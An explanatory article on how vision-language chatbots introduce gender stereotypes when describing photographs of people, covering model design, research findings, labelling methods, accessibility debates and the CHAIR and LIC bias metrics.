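# Gender stereotypes in chatbot descriptions of photographs

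## How a chatbot describes a person in a photograph

Many chatbots can describe a person in a photograph. A user uploads the photograph with a request such as "describe this person" and receives a few sentences about the person's face, hair, clothes and surroundings. These sentences are generated by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Some of the descriptions contain gender stereotypes. They may call a motorcyclist a man although a helmet hides the face, say a man is wearing a suit when he is not, or call a woman in hospital clothing a nurse when nothing in the picture shows her job. Researchers have studied such errors since at least 2017, first in systems that labelled or captioned images and later in chatbots. Most of their studies record perceived gender, meaning whether a viewer takes the person for a man or a woman, which may differ from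 how the person identifies.

### From image to text

Most current vision-language models share a design, described in *LRCP* (2026), that connects an image encoder, a projector and a language model in that order. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so the vectors capture both local detail and the structure of the whole scene, as Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The vector for a patch of sleeve can therefore carry information about the face above it.

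According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors.

The projector, which *LatentLens* (2026) describes as usually a small trained network, converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Its outputs are called visual tokens. Developers normally start with an existing language model. Alibaba's developers, for example, started Qwen2.5-VL from the weights of a finished text model, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). For its successor, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage that adjusted only the projector, using captioned images and similar data. The developers then trained all the parts together. A vision-language model thus learns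 from both ordinary text and captioned pictures. This training gives it a prior, which is what it would predict before using the evidence in a particular image.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's request and produces the description one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, outputs one of them, and adds it to the text on which the next step depends. If $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $T$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the description, then

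$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid V,T)=\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V,T,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Each new word depends on the photograph, through $V$, and on every word already written. Some systems always output the most probable token. Others draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same photograph can produce different descriptions on different runs.

A chatbot might describe a photograph of a person in a long blue tunic in a hospital corridor as "A woman in a blue dress, probably a nurse, stands in a corridor." After "A", the likely next words include "person", "man" and "woman". Once the model has output "woman", the words "in a blue" follow easily because the colour is plain in the picture. The garment's outline fits "tunic", "uniform" and "dress", but English text pairs "woman" with "dress" far more often than it pairs "man" with "dress", so "woman" makes "dress" the more likely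 choice. After "probably a", both "nurse" and "doctor" suit a hospital corridor, but "woman" and "dress" each raise the probability of "nurse". If the second word had been "man", the same photograph could have led to "tunic" and "doctor".

The example is invented, but *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) documents the effect in a real model. The study examined COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. In the training captions, "a man in a" occurred 2,658 times and was followed by "suit" 433 times, or about 16 percent. A captioning model trained on COCO then produced "a man in a suit and tie" for photographs that showed neither, including one taken in a bathroom. The model also left out suits that women were wearing.

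Bhargava's cases are selected examples and cannot separate the influence of the written word from that of the picture. In *Worst of Both Worlds*, Srinivasan and Bisk (2021) separated the two using VL-BERT, an older model that fills in a blank in a caption. They gave it a photograph with a caption such as "The woman is carrying a ___", then changed only the noun to "man" or "person". Compared with "person", "woman" made "purse" much more probable and "man" made it much less probable. The probabilities of "briefcase", "apron" and "beer" also changed with the noun, while those of "suit" and "wine" hardly changed. The photograph stayed the same, so it cannot explain these shifts. The test covered six objects with twelve photographs each, and VL-BERT does not write from left to right, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a current chatbot.

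A neutral noun does not remove the problem entirely. When Srinivasan and Bisk wrote "person" in every caption, photographs of women still raised the probability of "purse" and "apron" more than photographs of men did. Perceived gender can affect the language model through the visual tokens even if the text contains no gendered word. This comparison is weaker evidence than swapping the noun, however, because the photographs differ and a purse may be easier to see in some of them.

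The earlier text also seems to influence word choice more as a description gets longer. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) reports that language priors come to dominate the choice of words as a caption proceeds, and that the rate of hallucinated details, those not in the photograph, rises too. In eight models, *IKOD* (2025) found hallucinated objects 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points further into the caption than real ones. This may be partly because captions tend to begin with large, obvious objects and leave the harder ones for the end. Either way, a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs has more room for such errors than a ten-word caption.

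### Two directions of error

Stereotypes can lead a model to infer the wrong gender from a person's clothing or setting, or the wrong clothing or role from their gender. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) gives examples of both. One captioning model described a girl on a skateboard as "a young boy riding a skateboard" because skateboards appeared with men more than 90 percent of the time in the training data. The same model described a man in a jacket as "a man wearing a suit holding a banana". The word "suit" appeared with men 82 percent of the time.

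It is often unclear from the finished caption whether an object skewed the model's choice of gender or the person's gender skewed its choice of object. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) use the example "a woman is holding a knife" in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*. If a knife in the picture made "woman" more probable, they would add training images of men with knives. If the sight of a woman made "knife" more probable, it would be useful to add images of women holding other things.

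Nair and colleagues tell the two apart across a whole collection by blanking out words. They remove the gender words, so that "a man with a guitar" becomes "a ___ with a guitar", and have a separate classifier guess the person's gender from what remains. If it succeeds more often on the model's captions than on human ones, the model has tied objects and activities more closely to gender than people did. To test the opposite direction, they blank out the objects and have the classifier guess those. The comparison with human captions is necessary because women and men in photographs differ in dress and activity, and an accurate caption will reflect that. But a model that matches the human captions can still be reproducing a stereotype. Bhargava found COCO captions in which the annotators had themselves guessed a person's gender, for example by calling an unidentifiable motorcyclist a man.

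Nair and colleagues also covered more and more of the person in each photograph. As they did, one captioning model, BLIP, relied more on the surrounding objects to choose a gender word. Their score for this influence rose from about 10 to 33, out of a maximum of 100.

### What descriptions of people contain

Chatbot descriptions are longer than ten-word captions and have room for more detail. Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026) analysed the content of such descriptions in *How LLMs See People*. They randomly selected portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and obtained 300 descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from Meta's much smaller Llama 3.2. They then counted words and grouped those that tended to occur together.

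The Qwen2.5-VL descriptions fell into seven topics: hair, posture, body build, accessories, clothing, facial features and the background. The Llama 3.2 descriptions covered much the same topics but included little about accessories. This agreement is less meaningful because the prompt asked for facial features, body type, posture, clothing and accessories by name. The result for hair is more informative because "hair" was the most frequent descriptive word for both models even though the prompt did not list it.

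Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL differed most in how often they named gender. The prompt told both models to avoid assumptions beyond what is visible. "Woman" and "man" were still among the three most frequent words in the Llama 3.2 descriptions, after common words such as "the" were removed, while gender terms were rare in those from Qwen2.5-VL. When asked directly about one portrait, however, Qwen2.5-VL answered that the person appeared to be male, citing the short hair, the facial structure and a style of clothing "typically associated with males".

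In the Llama 3.2 descriptions, "woman" also fell into a group with "attire", "elegance", "formal" and "professional", and "man" into a group with "face", "head", "shoulders" and "background". Celebrity photographs often show women in evening dress at formal events, and accurate descriptions would produce a similar grouping. Roxo and colleagues did not check the descriptions against the individual photographs, so the study cannot show whether the grouping reflects a stereotype. They also remark that "woman" and "man" add little to the subject of their groups.

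### Earlier findings

The first influential measurements came from simpler systems. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label an image with details such as the activity it shows and who is performing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men among the people labelled as doing it, both in the training images and in the model's output for new images. Men made up 33 percent of the people cooking in the training images but only 16 percent in the output. Across all activities that skewed towards one gender, the skew grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by about 7 points where it was already strong.

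The models had therefore exaggerated a pattern in their training images, an effect now known as bias amplification. A plausible cause is that guessing the more common answer improves a model's accuracy when a picture is unclear. If two thirds of cooks in the training images are women, "woman" is the more accurate guess for an unclear picture of a cook, and a model that always makes that guess will label nearly all cooks as women. The calculation assumes that the new images have the same mix of people as the training images. It also counts only how often each gender is paired with each activity, so it cannot show whether the models mistook male cooks for women or mistook what the men were doing.

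*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined the gender words in full image captions. The training images showed about three men for every woman. A standard captioning model used the wrong gender word for 34 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men, and a neutral word such as "person" for about a fifth of each.

Burns and colleagues tested which part of a picture the gender word was based on. They blocked out one small region at a time and recorded how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The region with the largest effect lay on the person in only 43 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for a region picked at random. In one photograph of a man, the caption gave the right gender, but the evidence came from elsewhere in the scene. They call this being "right for the wrong reasons", and counting wrong gender words does not detect it.

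Burns and colleagues then trained a model, Equalizer, to choose the gender word based on the person's appearance. Equalizer made far fewer gender errors, but *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, showed that the model strengthened the influence of gender on the rest of the caption for some objects. Hirota and colleagues give an example in which Equalizer changed "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water" to "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

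In plain captions, the gap in gender naming has since almost closed. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, found that error rates for women and men were within two percentage points of each other in six open models, counting captions without a gender word as correct. These rates cover only the gender word, so the same caption can still be wrong about the person's clothes or job.

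### Who uses the descriptions

Blind and partially sighted people use image descriptions to learn what a photograph shows, and they are the users least able to notice a mistake because they cannot compare the text with the picture. Nair and colleagues mention this use and automatic image tagging. Tags and descriptions are also used in image search, where a photograph of a doctor wrongly labelled "nurse" will appear under "nurse" and may be missing under "doctor". Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) name content moderation as another use in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They also point out that some search, ranking and hiring tools use a model's internal vectors directly, so careful wording in the description does not protect against stereotypes in those tools.

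Chatbot descriptions are also used to train other models. For Qwen3-VL, the developers collected captioned images from the web and used a version of the older Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite the captions with more detail about objects' attributes and the setting. If the older model adds a garment or a job based on learned associations rather than the picture, and filtering doesn't remove it, the newer model is trained on that detail as if it were correct.

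## Deciding which statements the photograph supports

To find stereotypes in a chatbot's descriptions, a tester has to compare them with the photographs. A whole description is hard to mark as right or wrong, because one sentence can combine an accurate colour, a wrong garment and a guess about a job. So the tester splits the description into single claims and checks each one.

### Labelling a description

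A claim is the smallest part of a description that can be true or false on its own. "A woman in a blue dress" contains three: the person is a woman, the garment is a dress, and the garment is blue. The tester gives each claim one of four labels:

- Gender attribution: the claim that the person is a man, woman, boy or girl, even if only a pronoun such as "she" conveys it.
- Supported statement: a claim that a viewer can confirm from the photograph alone.
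- Hallucinated detail: an object, garment or person that the photograph does not contain.
- Unsupported inference: a claim that goes beyond what is visible, such as a job or family role that the image does not show.

It helps to check first whether a claim is about the person's gender. Such a claim always goes under gender attribution, because people disagree about whether a photograph can support one. For any other claim, the tester tries to point to the part of the photograph that confirms it. If no part does, a claim about something a photograph could show, such as a necklace, is a hallucinated detail, and a claim about something a photograph cannot settle, such as a job, is an unsupported inference.

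The invented hospital photograph shows a smiling person with shoulder-length hair, a long blue tunic and trousers. The person stands in a corridor beneath a sign for the X-ray department, holding a clipboard. There is no jewellery, and the badge is too small to read. A chatbot describes the photograph as follows: "A woman in a blue dress and a silver necklace stands in a hospital corridor. She is smiling and holding a clipboard. She is probably a nurse who enjoys her work."

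| Claim | What the photograph shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a woman | Face, hair and build that most viewers would take for a woman's | Gender attribution |
| The garment is a dress | A tunic over trousers | Hallucinated detail |
| The garment is blue | A blue tunic | Supported statement |
| She is wearing a silver necklace | No jewellery | Hallucinated detail |
| She is standing | A standing person | Supported statement |
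| The place is a hospital corridor | A corridor with an X-ray sign | Supported statement |
| She is smiling | A smile | Supported statement |
| She is holding a clipboard | A clipboard in one hand | Supported statement |
| She is a nurse | A tunic that other hospital staff also wear | Unsupported inference |
| She enjoys her work | A smile, which could have many causes | Unsupported inference |

Five of the ten claims are supported. The pronouns only repeat the claim in "a woman", so the tester counts the gender attribution once.

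The dress and the necklace are both labelled as hallucinated details, but the dress is a wrong name for a real garment, while the necklace has no counterpart in the picture. *Room for improvement in automatic image description* (van Miltenburg and Elliott, 2017) also separates these errors when classifying a captioning model's mistakes. The word "probably" does not change the label for "nurse", because the photograph contains no more evidence for a hedged guess than for a confident one. The tester should still record the hedge, since it warns the reader.

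A photograph can support a statement about someone's job if their badge is readable or they are doing something that only one profession does. Testers should write down what counts as enough evidence before they see any descriptions. Otherwise they may accept "nurse" for a woman in a tunic but ask for more proof when the person looks like a man. Automatic scores can detect some hallucinated objects, but they do not cover jobs or family roles.

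Each gender attribution also needs a check against perceived gender. Several viewers who have not read the description look at the photograph and answer "man", "woman" or "cannot tell". If they agree on a gender, the chatbot's word counts as a match or a mismatch. If most of them cannot tell, as with a motorcyclist in a closed helmet, the photograph does not support any gender word. A description without a gender word counts as neutral.

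### The same inferences in human captions

People who label descriptions can make the same unsupported inferences as the chatbot. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) reports many examples from a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five human-written captions. The researchers who built an earlier part of the collection had assumed that captions written without background information would describe only what the image shows.

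One of the photographs shows a blonde woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. Only one of its five captions is limited to what is visible. The others call the people employees, or describe a manager discussing job performance or a boss telling someone off. In two of them, the woman is the subordinate.

The paper calls such statements unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six groups: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. Relation and occupation matter most for gender stereotypes. Caption writers assumed that older people with children were the children's parents, and that men and women together were lovers. They called a man in a workshop a graphics designer. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how common the inferences are.

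According to *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), people who wrote captions in Dutch and German also often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother. For one photograph, writers in Dutch, German and English all suggested that the woman was a grandmother.

Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that the photograph supports a claim. If five people call a woman the mother, they may share an expectation, and adding more raters will not remove it. Asking raters to name the evidence for each claim is better. They can also ask themselves whether they would accept the claim if the person looked like the other gender and nothing else in the picture changed.

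A set of descriptions can also be stereotyped when the photographs support every claim in it. Van Miltenburg found that at least one caption mentioned the baby's ethnicity for 5 of 504 photographs of white babies, 3 of 66 of Asian babies and 4 of 36 of black babies. The counts are small, but they suggest that the caption writers treated white as the default. A tester can make the same comparison for gender, for example by counting how often descriptions mention visible hairstyles or jewellery for women and for men.

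### How readers rate the errors

The labels sort errors by kind but do not measure how much each kind matters to a reader. To find out, van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, asked 61 volunteers, nearly all native Chinese speakers, to rate faulty captions from 0 to 100. They wrote an accurate caption for each of seven photographs, then changed one Chinese character at a time to make the person's gender, age, type of clothing or clothing colour wrong. For example, "a man in a yellow shirt" became "a woman in a yellow shirt" or "a man in a yellow coat".

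Captions with the wrong clothing colour received the lowest average rating, 36.5. Those with the wrong gender averaged 41.0, the wrong garment 45.9 and the wrong age 50.6. The gap between gender and garment errors was too small to rule out chance once the researchers had corrected for making several comparisons. Ratings differed little between captions that turned a man into a woman and those that turned a woman into a man.

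In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 25 students in a laboratory and found a different order. In the photograph part, the students saw only the picture and the faulty caption, while the earlier volunteers had also seen the correct caption. Gender errors received the lowest ratings, averaging about 25, followed by colour errors at about 33 and age and garment errors at about 53 each. In a student thesis, *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, Heracleous (2022) also found that English speakers rated some kinds of error as worse than others.

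In both Chinese experiments, readers forgave a wrong garment more readily than a wrong colour. Calling a tunic a dress is a garment error, so a chatbot could make this mistake often and still receive good overall ratings. This is a reason to report the number of claims under each label.

Using a chatbot as the rater distorts the scores in a different way. Sun and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Like the students, it gave gender errors the lowest scores, but it penalised colour errors about as lightly as age errors.

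All these raters could see the photographs or had a correct caption for comparison, and the mistakes were deliberately obvious. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend other methods, such as interviews, for studying how errors affect blind users, who cannot make that comparison.

### Whether to name gender at all

The main argument for neutral wording is that a photograph shows a person's face, hair and clothes but not how the person identifies. A wrong gender word can hurt the person described and mislead a blind reader. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), Hanley, Barocas and colleagues found both concerns in Facebook's explanation of the automatic descriptions it introduced for blind users in 2016. Facebook left the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" out of these descriptions. In 2020, Google replaced gender labels with words such as "person" in an image recognition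 service for developers.

People can still infer gender from neutral wording. Facebook's list of permitted words included "beard" and "jewelry", which many listeners would take as clues. A neutral noun can also hide a model's assumption that the person is a man.

The argument for describing gender is equal access. Guidelines from the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York, which Hanley and colleagues compare with Facebook's policy, are based on the principle that blind visitors should be told whatever sighted visitors can see. They advise staff to describe gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable" and otherwise to write "person". The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago is stricter and asks that gender be both evident and verifiable. Museum staff can sometimes look the person up or ask them, but a chatbot working from a single photograph usually cannot.

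Blind people want different things from image descriptions in different settings. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 people who are blind or have low vision about images in seven settings, including news, shopping and dating sites. The title comes from a participant's complaint about Facebook descriptions that listed a person, shoes and trees but left out the clothes.

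On social networks, participants mainly wanted to know about people's facial expressions, what they were doing and any remarkable clothes. When shopping for clothes, they wanted the colour first, then the style and fit. For dating sites, they asked about hair, body type and clothing. One participant wanted to know from a company's photographs whether its board members were "a bunch of white guys", which a description without gender could not answer. Hanley and colleagues also cite these interviews as evidence that users want to know people's gender on social networks. The reader's purpose may matter too. For *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 people about how the site and the reader's purpose together affect what a description should contain.

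The people most likely to be misdescribed are more cautious about identity labels. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read on-screen text aloud. All were non-binary, transgender, Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Twenty-four preferred details such as hairstyle and clothing to identity labels when the writer could not confirm how the photographed person identifies. Two thought sighted writers should share any assumptions they make about identity. Some of the non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions of themselves to name their gender correctly.

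They were divided about automatic descriptions of race, gender and disability. Six favoured releasing them and improving them over time, nine wanted companies to deal with bias first, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on their own photographs. The app had described the participant as a 35-year-old woman and as a 50-year-old man.

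Bennett and colleagues deliberately recruited people whom software often misidentifies, so their numbers do not represent blind users in general. The other interviews are also too few to show how common each preference is, but they offer little support for a single rule for every photograph.

Preferring concrete details makes it more important to describe clothing accurately. If a chatbot replaces "a woman in a blue dress" with "a person in a blue dress", a listener will probably still imagine a woman. If the garment is actually a tunic, the description is misleading even though its wording is gender-neutral.

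A tester can measure a chatbot's use of gender words without deciding whether neutral wording is better. The results can include how often the chatbot names a gender, how often that gender matches what viewers perceive, and how often it names one when viewers cannot tell. Both supporters and opponents of neutral wording have reason to object when the chatbot names a gender that is wrong or that viewers cannot tell from the picture, though supporters may object to correct gender words too.

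### Company rules on describing people

When OpenAI released image input for GPT-4 in 2023, its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* defined "ungrounded inferences" as those "not justified by the information the user has provided" in the image or text. One of its examples is the question "what job does she have?" about a photograph of a person. Testers also asked an early version of the model to advise a woman in a picture, and its answer was about body weight and body positivity.

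OpenAI made the released model refuse requests for such inferences about people. It called this a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer in low-risk situations. It also made the model refuse most requests about sensitive traits, including gender, age and race.

Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested the model with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, a group that later grew to 16,000. The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces and visible features of people they met, people on social media and themselves. OpenAI responded by designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes app describe people without identifying them by name.

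OpenAI's 2023 definition is close to the definition of an unsupported inference, but OpenAI tested whether the model refused direct questions. A chatbot may refuse to answer "what job does she have?" and still add "probably a nurse" when a user asks for a description, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that its descriptions leave out such guesses.

Other companies had different rules. Hanley and colleagues report that in April 2021 Amazon's image recognition service still predicted "male" or "female" from a face, while Microsoft's captions appeared to mention gender only in some cases. All these policies date from 2023 or earlier, and companies have replaced their chatbots' models several times since, so a tester has to run a current chatbot to find out how it behaves.

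### A test with fashion photographs

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) reports such a test of GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. The researchers chose 50 photographs from a public fashion collection, 25 from its "men" category and 25 from its "women" category. Each chatbot described every photograph twice in Spanish, producing 300 captions. The researchers started a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

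They treated the collection's category as the person's actual gender. Two annotators then judged whether the person's clothes, hair, shoes and other features looked stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither, and a third settled disagreements. On this basis the researchers sorted the photographs into three groups:

- Aligned: the appearance fits the stereotype for the person's gender (43 photographs).
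- Defiant: the appearance fits the stereotype for the other gender (4 photographs, showing three men and one woman).
- Non-stereotypical: the appearance fits neither stereotype (3 photographs).

A caption counted as neutral if it did not explicitly refer to gender. This rule is useful in Spanish, where the word for "person", *persona*, is grammatically feminine and takes feminine adjectives even when the person is a man. The researchers combined the two captions for each photograph and gave any gender word priority over a neutral caption. If one caption was neutral and the other called the person a man, the photograph counted as "man".

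GPT-4o's answer matched the person's gender for 88 percent of the photographs, was wrong for 2 percent and was neutral for 10 percent. Copilot's figures were 44, 6 and 50 percent, and Grok's were 90, 0 and 10 percent. In numbers of photographs, the results were:

| Group | Photographs | GPT-4o: match, mismatch, neutral | Copilot: match, mismatch, neutral | Grok: match, mismatch, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
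| Aligned | 43 | 41, 0, 2 | 21, 1, 21 | 41, 0, 2 |
| Defiant | 4 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
| Non-stereotypical | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| All | 50 | 44, 1, 5 | 22, 3, 25 | 45, 0, 5 |

Villalba-Osés and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Grok reinforce gender stereotypes more than Copilot does. Most of their evidence comes from the aligned photographs, which cannot support this conclusion. If a photograph shows a woman with long hair and a dress, the study counts the answer "woman" as both correct and stereotypical. GPT-4o was correct on 41 aligned photographs and "stereotypical" on the same 41. A model that judged gender only from the clothes and hair would get the same result on these photographs as one that recognised every person's gender correctly.

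The non-stereotypical photographs do not help either. GPT-4o and Grok named the right gender in all three, but the study's tables count these answers as stereotypical too, even though the annotators had found no stereotype in those photographs.

Only the four defiant photographs can separate a correct answer from a stereotypical one, because there the two differ. GPT-4o was wrong about one of the four and neutral about the others. One in four is 25 percent, but so small a sample is compatible with very different error rates. The exact 95 percent interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range. Its lower limit, $p_L$, is the error rate at which one or more mistakes in four photographs would have a probability of 2.5 percent. Its upper limit, $p_U$, is the rate at which one mistake or none would have that probability:

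$$1-(1-p_L)^4=0.025, \qquad (1-p_U)^4+4p_U(1-p_U)^3=0.025.$$

The solutions are $p_L \approx 0.006$ and $p_U \approx 0.806$. Even if the four photographs were a random sample of defiant images, GPT-4o's true error rate on such images could lie between about 1 and 81 percent. Grok made no mistakes on the four, but the same method gives an upper limit of about 60 percent for its error rate. The data therefore cannot show that Grok is more reliable than GPT-4o.

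GPT-4o's one mistake also depends on how the researchers combined the captions. The photograph showed a woman whose clothes and shoes the annotators had classed as male. One of GPT-4o's two captions called her a man, and the other was neutral. If the researchers had required both captions to agree, GPT-4o would have had no mismatches.

The results more strongly suggest that GPT-4o and Grok become more cautious when a person's appearance conflicts with a stereotype. Each model avoided a gender word for three of the four defiant photographs but for only two of the 43 aligned ones. If neutral answers were unrelated to the group, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. However, the four defiant photographs may also have been unclear in other ways. The caution avoids errors, but it also means that the models usually call a man in typical menswear a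 man and may call a man in feminine clothes only a person.

Copilot's results are not directly comparable with the others because it received a different prompt. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe "the person" in the image. Copilot's captions for this prompt were consistently neutral, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. Copilot named the right gender for 44 percent of photographs, but with a prompt that invited it to choose one. With the original prompt, the gap between Copilot and the other two would probably have been larger. Changing a few words in a prompt can therefore make a chatbot stop using neutral wording.

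Villalba-Osés and colleagues compared the three chatbots with a chi-squared test and obtained $\chi^2(4)=35.49$. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a million. Treating the 150 answers in the bottom row of the table as if each came from a different photograph gives the same figure. But each photograph contributed three answers, one per chatbot, and a picture that is unclear to one model is likely to be unclear to the others. The test also works poorly when some outcomes are very rare, and there were only four mismatches.

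A paired test, such as McNemar's, would compare two chatbots photograph by photograph. The published totals do not show which photographs each chatbot described neutrally, but they are enough to work out the case that gives the weakest evidence of a difference. In that case, GPT-4o alone named a gender for 25 photographs and Copilot alone did so for 5, and an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The difference between GPT-4o and Copilot is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the different prompts could explain it.

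The study would be more informative if it used one prompt for all the chatbots and many more defiant photographs. If a chatbot made 18 mistakes on 72 such photographs, its error rate would again be 25 percent, but the exact interval would run from about 16 to 37 percent.

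## Checking for clothing and objects that are not there

After labelling the claims in a chatbot's descriptions, a tester can count the hallucinated details and check whether they differ between women and men. The automatic score CHAIR counts invented objects but covers almost no clothing. Another score, LIC, compares captions of women and men without checking them against the photographs. The tester therefore has to count invented dresses, skirts and suits separately.

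### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions. The first is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph, and the second is the share of captions that mention at least one such object:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

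One model in the study produced the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. If the model then wrote three more captions that mentioned a total of seven objects, all present in the photographs, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would fall to 1/10 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ to 1/4.

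A program matches the words of each caption to the 80 types of object that annotators marked in the COCO photographs, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It counts an object as present if the annotators marked it or a human caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, and the caption writers left out many objects that the annotators had marked. By this count, 7.4 to 17.7 percent of the captions from the captioning models of 2018 included an object that was not in the photograph.

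The 80 types include ties, handbags, backpacks and umbrellas but no dresses, skirts or trousers, so CHAIR cannot detect an invented dress. Bhargava's captioning model described men as wearing "a suit and tie" when they wore neither, and CHAIR would count the tie as an error but not the suit. It would count no errors in the invented hospital description, although the dress and necklace are both hallucinated. CHAIR also counts both men and women as "person", so it does not count an error when a caption adds a man to a photograph that shows only a woman.

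$\text{CHAIR}_s$ also rises with the length of a description. If each mention of an object has the same probability $h$ of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with $m$ mentions contains at least one invented object with probability $1-(1-h)^m$. For $h=0.05$, that is about 10 percent with two mentions and 34 percent with eight. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is therefore better for comparing chatbots whose descriptions differ in length. Researchers still use both versions for long answers. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies them to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

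### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

A tester can calculate CHAIR separately for photographs of women and men, but the score itself does not involve gender. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) proposed one that does, called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). As in the later test by Nair and colleagues, a classifier guesses the person's gender from captions with the gender words removed. The classifier's confidence is averaged over all the captions, with wrong guesses counted as zero. LIC is the average for the model's captions minus the average for human captions of the same photographs.

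If $a_i$ is the gender recorded for photograph $i$, $\hat a_i$ the classifier's guess and $s_i$ its confidence in that guess, the score for $N$ captions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i=a_i],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the classifier guesses three of four captions correctly, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is then 2.4/4 = 0.6, or 60 on the scale of 0 to 100 that the study uses. Pure guessing would give 25, because the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of one half. LIC is the model's score minus the human score, and a positive value means that the model's captions give away more about gender than the human ones.

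All nine captioning models in the study had positive LIC values, from 3.7 to 11.8. The human captions scored 38 to 40, well above 25. OSCAR used the wrong gender for only 1.4 percent of people but had an LIC of 9.2, so its accuracy with gender words did not carry over to the rest of the caption. Equalizer, the model designed to base gender words on the person's appearance, had the highest LIC. Its correction reduced gender errors from 12.9 to 7.7 percent but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8.

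Hirota and colleagues (2022) suggest that Equalizer adds words that fit the gender it has predicted but not the image, such as suits and ties for men. According to *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024), the 2022 study also found captions that described women in pink dresses they were not wearing. These are selected examples, and the 2022 study does not count how often such errors occur.

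LIC does not count invented clothing and objects either. The words "in a pink dress" help the classifier predict "woman" whether or not the dress is real. Subtracting the human score corrects for this only if people mention about as much clothing as the model does. Adding accurate details about hair length, shoes and jewellery to a ten-word caption will usually raise LIC.

The result also depends on the classifier. When the sentences were encoded in a different way, the lowest LIC fell from 3.7 to −0.8 and Equalizer's fell from 11.8 to 7.3, though these two models still had the lowest and highest scores. Nair and colleagues cite other work in which LIC was inconsistent across encoders. A tester should therefore use the same encoder for every chatbot and, as in the 2022 study, train the classifier several times and average the results.

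In another experiment, the 2022 study blanked out the person and the object most strongly associated with gender before OSCAR described the picture. Its captions' score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still far above 25. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the language model is a major source of the bias. But the rest of the scene remained visible, and an accurate caption that mentions a ski slope or a kitchen can still give a clue to gender. Human captions of the intact photographs also scored about 39.

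### Short and enriched captions

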